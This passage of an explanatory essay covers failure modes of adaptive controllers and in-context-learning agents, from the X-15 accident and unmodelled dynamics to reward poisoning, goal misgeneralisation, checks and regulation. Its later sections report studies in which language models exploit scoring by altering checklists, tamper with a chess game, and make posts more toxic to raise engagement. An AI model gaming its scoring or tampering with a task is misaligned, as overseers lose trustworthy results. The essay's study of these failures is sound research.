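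The 80% loss is an assumption, and the simulation didn't reproduce every event. Adams recovered from the spin, for example, but the simulated aircraft never did. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combined reconstructed flight data with simulation and put more emphasis on how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the disturbance to experimental equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, but attributes the aircraft's break-up to oscillations caused by its adaptive controller, the MH-96. The pilot had stopped the spin by 10:34:30, leaving the aircraft in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, which it was known to do near maximum gain. The aircraft started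 to break up under the resulting loads 17 seconds after that.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same fault in simulation. They claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it, which goes well beyond their evidence. This controller's equations include a term for lost control effectiveness, the fault that the simulation introduced. The designers had enlarged the environment family to include this fault, so the result doesn't show how the controller would handle one they hadn't thought of.

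### How small errors can destabilise an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller can also become unstable without any fault. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analysed algorithms that came with proofs of stability. In simplified form, such an algorithm changes a gain k at the rate

dk/dt = w · e

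where w is a measured signal and e is the error between the actual and desired output. Suppose that both contain an oscillation at the same frequency ω:

w = b + c sin(ωt)

e = a sin(ωt + ψ)

The product of the two oscillations averages ½ac cos ψ over a cycle. This average is zero only if the oscillations are exactly a quarter-cycle apart; otherwise, the gain k keeps drifting. With a = c = 0.1 and the oscillations in step, k rises by 0.005 a second, or 18 in an hour. The oscillation could come from ordinary electrical hum in a sensor, which changing the gain won't remove.

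Every physical system also has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as slight flexing of the structure. The stability proofs applied only to systems without such dynamics. These dynamics can delay the response so much that a correction reinforces the error. At a low gain the resulting oscillations die away, but once the gain has drifted high enough, they grow with each cycle.

The 1983 paper concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The 1985 version limited this conclusion to the algorithms as they appeared in the literature. It added that varied commands, mainly at low frequencies, can help by giving the controller better evidence. Even then, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small amount of modelling error.

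Several remedies appeared around the same time, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). One of them, projection, keeps the adapted parameters within a chosen range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) shows that projection keeps the whole system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, calculates the limits, and demonstrates the method on Rohrs and colleagues' counterexample.

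*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) discusses both unmodelled dynamics and generalisation to unseen data. The comparison with meta-reinforcement learning is only an analogy, because the proofs don't cover neural policies. The analogy is closest for agents that adapt by gradient steps, because they also accumulate corrections from an error that may have another cause. If a robot's gripper slips, SCOUT could keep changing its estimate of where the weight lies. Restricting the estimate to its training range would stop it from drifting without limit, but the robot would still be adapting to the wrong cause of the failed lift.

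### False records in the context

An agent that learns from its context also learns from false entries in it. Suppose that, on a low-friction floor, a faulty sensor or an attacker reverses the sign of the reward for every hard push. The robot pushes hard once and loses 3 points but records a gain of 3, so it pushes hard nine more times. Its record then shows a gain of 30 points, although it has lost 30. The always-gentle policy doesn't use the record, so it would have earned 10 points.

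*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a defence for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues. After ordinary pretraining, the agent trains together with an attacker, which alters the rewards in the agent's context but keeps a separate record of the true ones. The agent learns to predict the best action from the altered context. It also updates its context after every step instead of every episode, so it can respond to an attacker that changes tactics. In bandit tests, the agent did better than standard bandit algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards.

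Training against false rewards makes an agent rely less on true ones. If a robot expects one reward in ten to have the wrong sign, a single hard push gives it odds of 9 to 1 instead of certainty, so it needs more evidence before taking a serious risk, even when nobody is attacking. An attack unlike those in training may still succeed. Run and Ding list context poisoning among the open problems.

When the dynamics are hidden, an agent can check the reward against other observations, which it can't do in a simple bandit. For example, the box's final position also reveals the friction, so the robot can notice when the position and the reward disagree. Rapid Motor Adaptation doesn't take rewards as input, so false rewards can't affect its adaptation, but false joint readings can. A language-model agent such as LaMer writes its conclusions into its own context, so one mistaken reflection can affect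 every later attempt, even after the false observation that caused it is gone.

### Adapting towards the wrong objective

An agent can also identify its environment correctly and then do the wrong thing in it. Suppose that in training a buzzer always sounds when a box reaches the far mark. A robot that learns to make the buzzer sound will score as well as one that learns to push the box to the mark. If the buzzer in the warehouse sounds for overshoots instead, the robot that learned to sound the buzzer will still test the floor, but it will then adjust its pushes to overshoot.

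Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce this mismatch inside a network. When tasks vary widely, a network that searches for good actions may outperform one that stores a fixed response to each situation. A network that searches needs an objective to rank actions. Training checks only behaviour, so this objective can differ from the designer's as long as both lead to the same behaviour in training. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and name RL² and the similar work of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues as the research that had come closest to producing one.

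In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, often passing the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common. These agents were not trained to adapt to new environments, but an adaptive agent could make the same mistake, since its context only helps if it has learned which evidence matters.

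However, neither skilful adaptation nor a mistake like this proves that a network contains an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches among possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside it. The maze network that Fang and Rajan examined reached its rewards by looking up marked memories, without the usual kind of planning. Similarly, a habit of running to the right would explain much of what happened in CoinRun. A tester can find the failure without knowing whether the network has an objective, because either way it should appear when the reward is separated from what usually accompanies it. The distinction matters more for predicting later behaviour, since a habit will probably keep producing the same mistake, whereas a system that searches could find new ways to pursue the wrong objective.

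Language-model agents can also learn to exploit a scoring system from feedback they get in deployment. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. With its earlier posts in its context, the agent can make each new post more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They point out that tests on fixed datasets miss this effect because the model's outputs in those tests don't affect its later inputs.

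In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models repeated attempts at tasks whose scoring they could exploit, for example by altering a checklist. After each attempt, the model received its reward, reflected on it and tried again, with its weights unchanged. All four models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, sometimes exploited the scoring. The method, which resembles LaMer's, elicited strategies that the models might never show on a first attempt, so a safety test that allows one attempt per task could miss them.

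Later reasoning models gamed their task with less prompting. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told models to win against a strong chess engine. Models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing it, whereas GPT-4o did so only after a prompt stating that normal play would not work. The experiment shows that the tendency exists, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback during the game.

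### Detection, resets and fallback controllers

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so a robot needs a separate check on whether any of them fits. On the third kind of floor, it might see 54 long slides in 100 pushes. The slippery hypothesis predicts 80 and the rough hypothesis predicts 20, each with a standard deviation of 4. The result is 6.5 standard deviations below the slippery prediction and even further from the rough one. The mismatch typically reaches three standard deviations after about 16 pushes, long before the robot's confidence becomes extreme.

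An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. During the last flight of the X-15-3, ground staff saw the telemetry become erratic a minute after launch, and a controller noted that it disagreed with the radar. Another noticed unusually large control movements, and the pilot, Adams, reported malfunction lights, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the clear signs of trouble.

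Clearing the agent's memory is a simple response to stale or false evidence, but the ten-box robot then has to test the floor again and loses 2 points on average. The reset also has to clear any notes or stored records that could return to the context. A reset won't help if the agent learned the wrong objective or the environment is outside the training family, because the agent will adapt the same way again.

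In those cases the system needs a fallback controller that doesn't depend on the failed component. For the ten-box robot, this could be the always-gentle policy. The X-15-3 had a fallback, since the pilot could disengage the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the oscillations, and that Adams forgot to do it under an extremely high workload. A fallback that needs a person to act within seconds may therefore go unused when it is needed.

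Checking each update before accepting it can prevent some errors from spreading. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot that plans tabletop tasks from pictures and instructions. One model selects safety rules for the scene, another writes a plan, and a third, the inspector, examines it. If the plan fails, the inspector corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the system calls for human help.

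Once a separate reviewer approves one of these corrections, the system also learns from it by updating the rule selector and the inspector and adding new rules to its library. The reviewer sees the same task and picture as the inspector, so both could miss a hazard that isn't visible in the picture. Calling for help works for a robot at a table because it can stop and wait, which an aircraft in a dive can't do.

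### Checking readiness after a change

Some changes don't show up in the agent's current data. If one of a robot's motors weakens but its present job hardly uses that motor, every measurement looks normal, and the failure appears only when a new job depends on the motor. Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call this dormant drift in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, a September preprint, and propose checking the robot before its next job is known.

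The check has two stages:

1. The robot carries out short test movements, each designed to exercise one motor. It compares the response with predictions for a healthy and a damaged motor, updates its belief about which motor (if any) has changed, and chooses the next test.
2. It uses a few more movements to estimate how much of the motor's strength remains. It then prepares a policy for every job it might get, with a lower bound on how well that policy should perform.

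When the new job arrives, the robot uses the prepared policy if the bound meets a required minimum, and a fallback otherwise.

To correct for a weakened motor, the robot multiplies its commands by

c = E[G] / E[G²]

where G is the fraction of strength that remains. If the robot knows that G is 0.5, it doubles its commands. If 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, c is only 1.2, because doubling the command to a healthy motor would be a large error. The lower bound on the return is

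L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return, and α is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With α = 10%, the bound is three standard deviations below the mean. A predicted return of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 then gives a bound of 0.75.

Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven others on simulated robots. The table shows how often each approach detected a fault.

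| Robot | Nguyen and Huynh's method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 24.0% |

Missed faults on the humanoid hardly affected the return, which was about 0.99 for every method. Across four robots, the method helped most with severe damage. When a motor kept only 20% of its strength, the method's return was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. In other simulators, the method had no advantage on mild faults, because the effects of these faults were hard to distinguish from noise.

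In the main comparison of fault diagnosis, 15% of the certificates were violated, the lowest rate among the methods. With kinds of damage absent from calibration, the rate was 27%, even though the robot chose its fallback 64% of the time. The formula's guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are well calibrated. The method also assumes that at most one motor has changed, and all of the tests were in simulation. On a real robot, a test movement could be dangerous, so it would need its own limits on harm.

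### How the rules treat adaptation after deployment

The definition of an AI system in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify with or without adaptiveness. A recital, which helps to interpret the law, describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. An RL² agent seems to fit this description because its behaviour changes with experience, although its weights don't.

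Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If such a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. It is unclear whether a fixed-weight agent "continues to learn" in this sense. If learning means changing weights, the provision doesn't cover the agent. But the agent's actions help to produce its context, which can create the kind of feedback loop the provision addresses, so a cautious developer would assume that it applies.

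The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. A poisoned context fits the second description better, because it reaches the agent as an input after training. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

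The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service and stays the same until a new version replaces it, so engineers can assess each version. A learning system keeps changing in operation, which makes this approach much harder to apply.

Engineers can examine and test a specific version of an agent with fixed weights, but its response to the same observation can still differ from one minute to the next. To assess it as a learned system, they would have to treat the starting memory, the rules for building the context and the conditions for a reset as parts of the version. They would also have to test it with many different histories, including false and outdated ones. The MH-96 used no machine learning but raises the same problem, because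 it also followed a set rule for changing its gain in flight.
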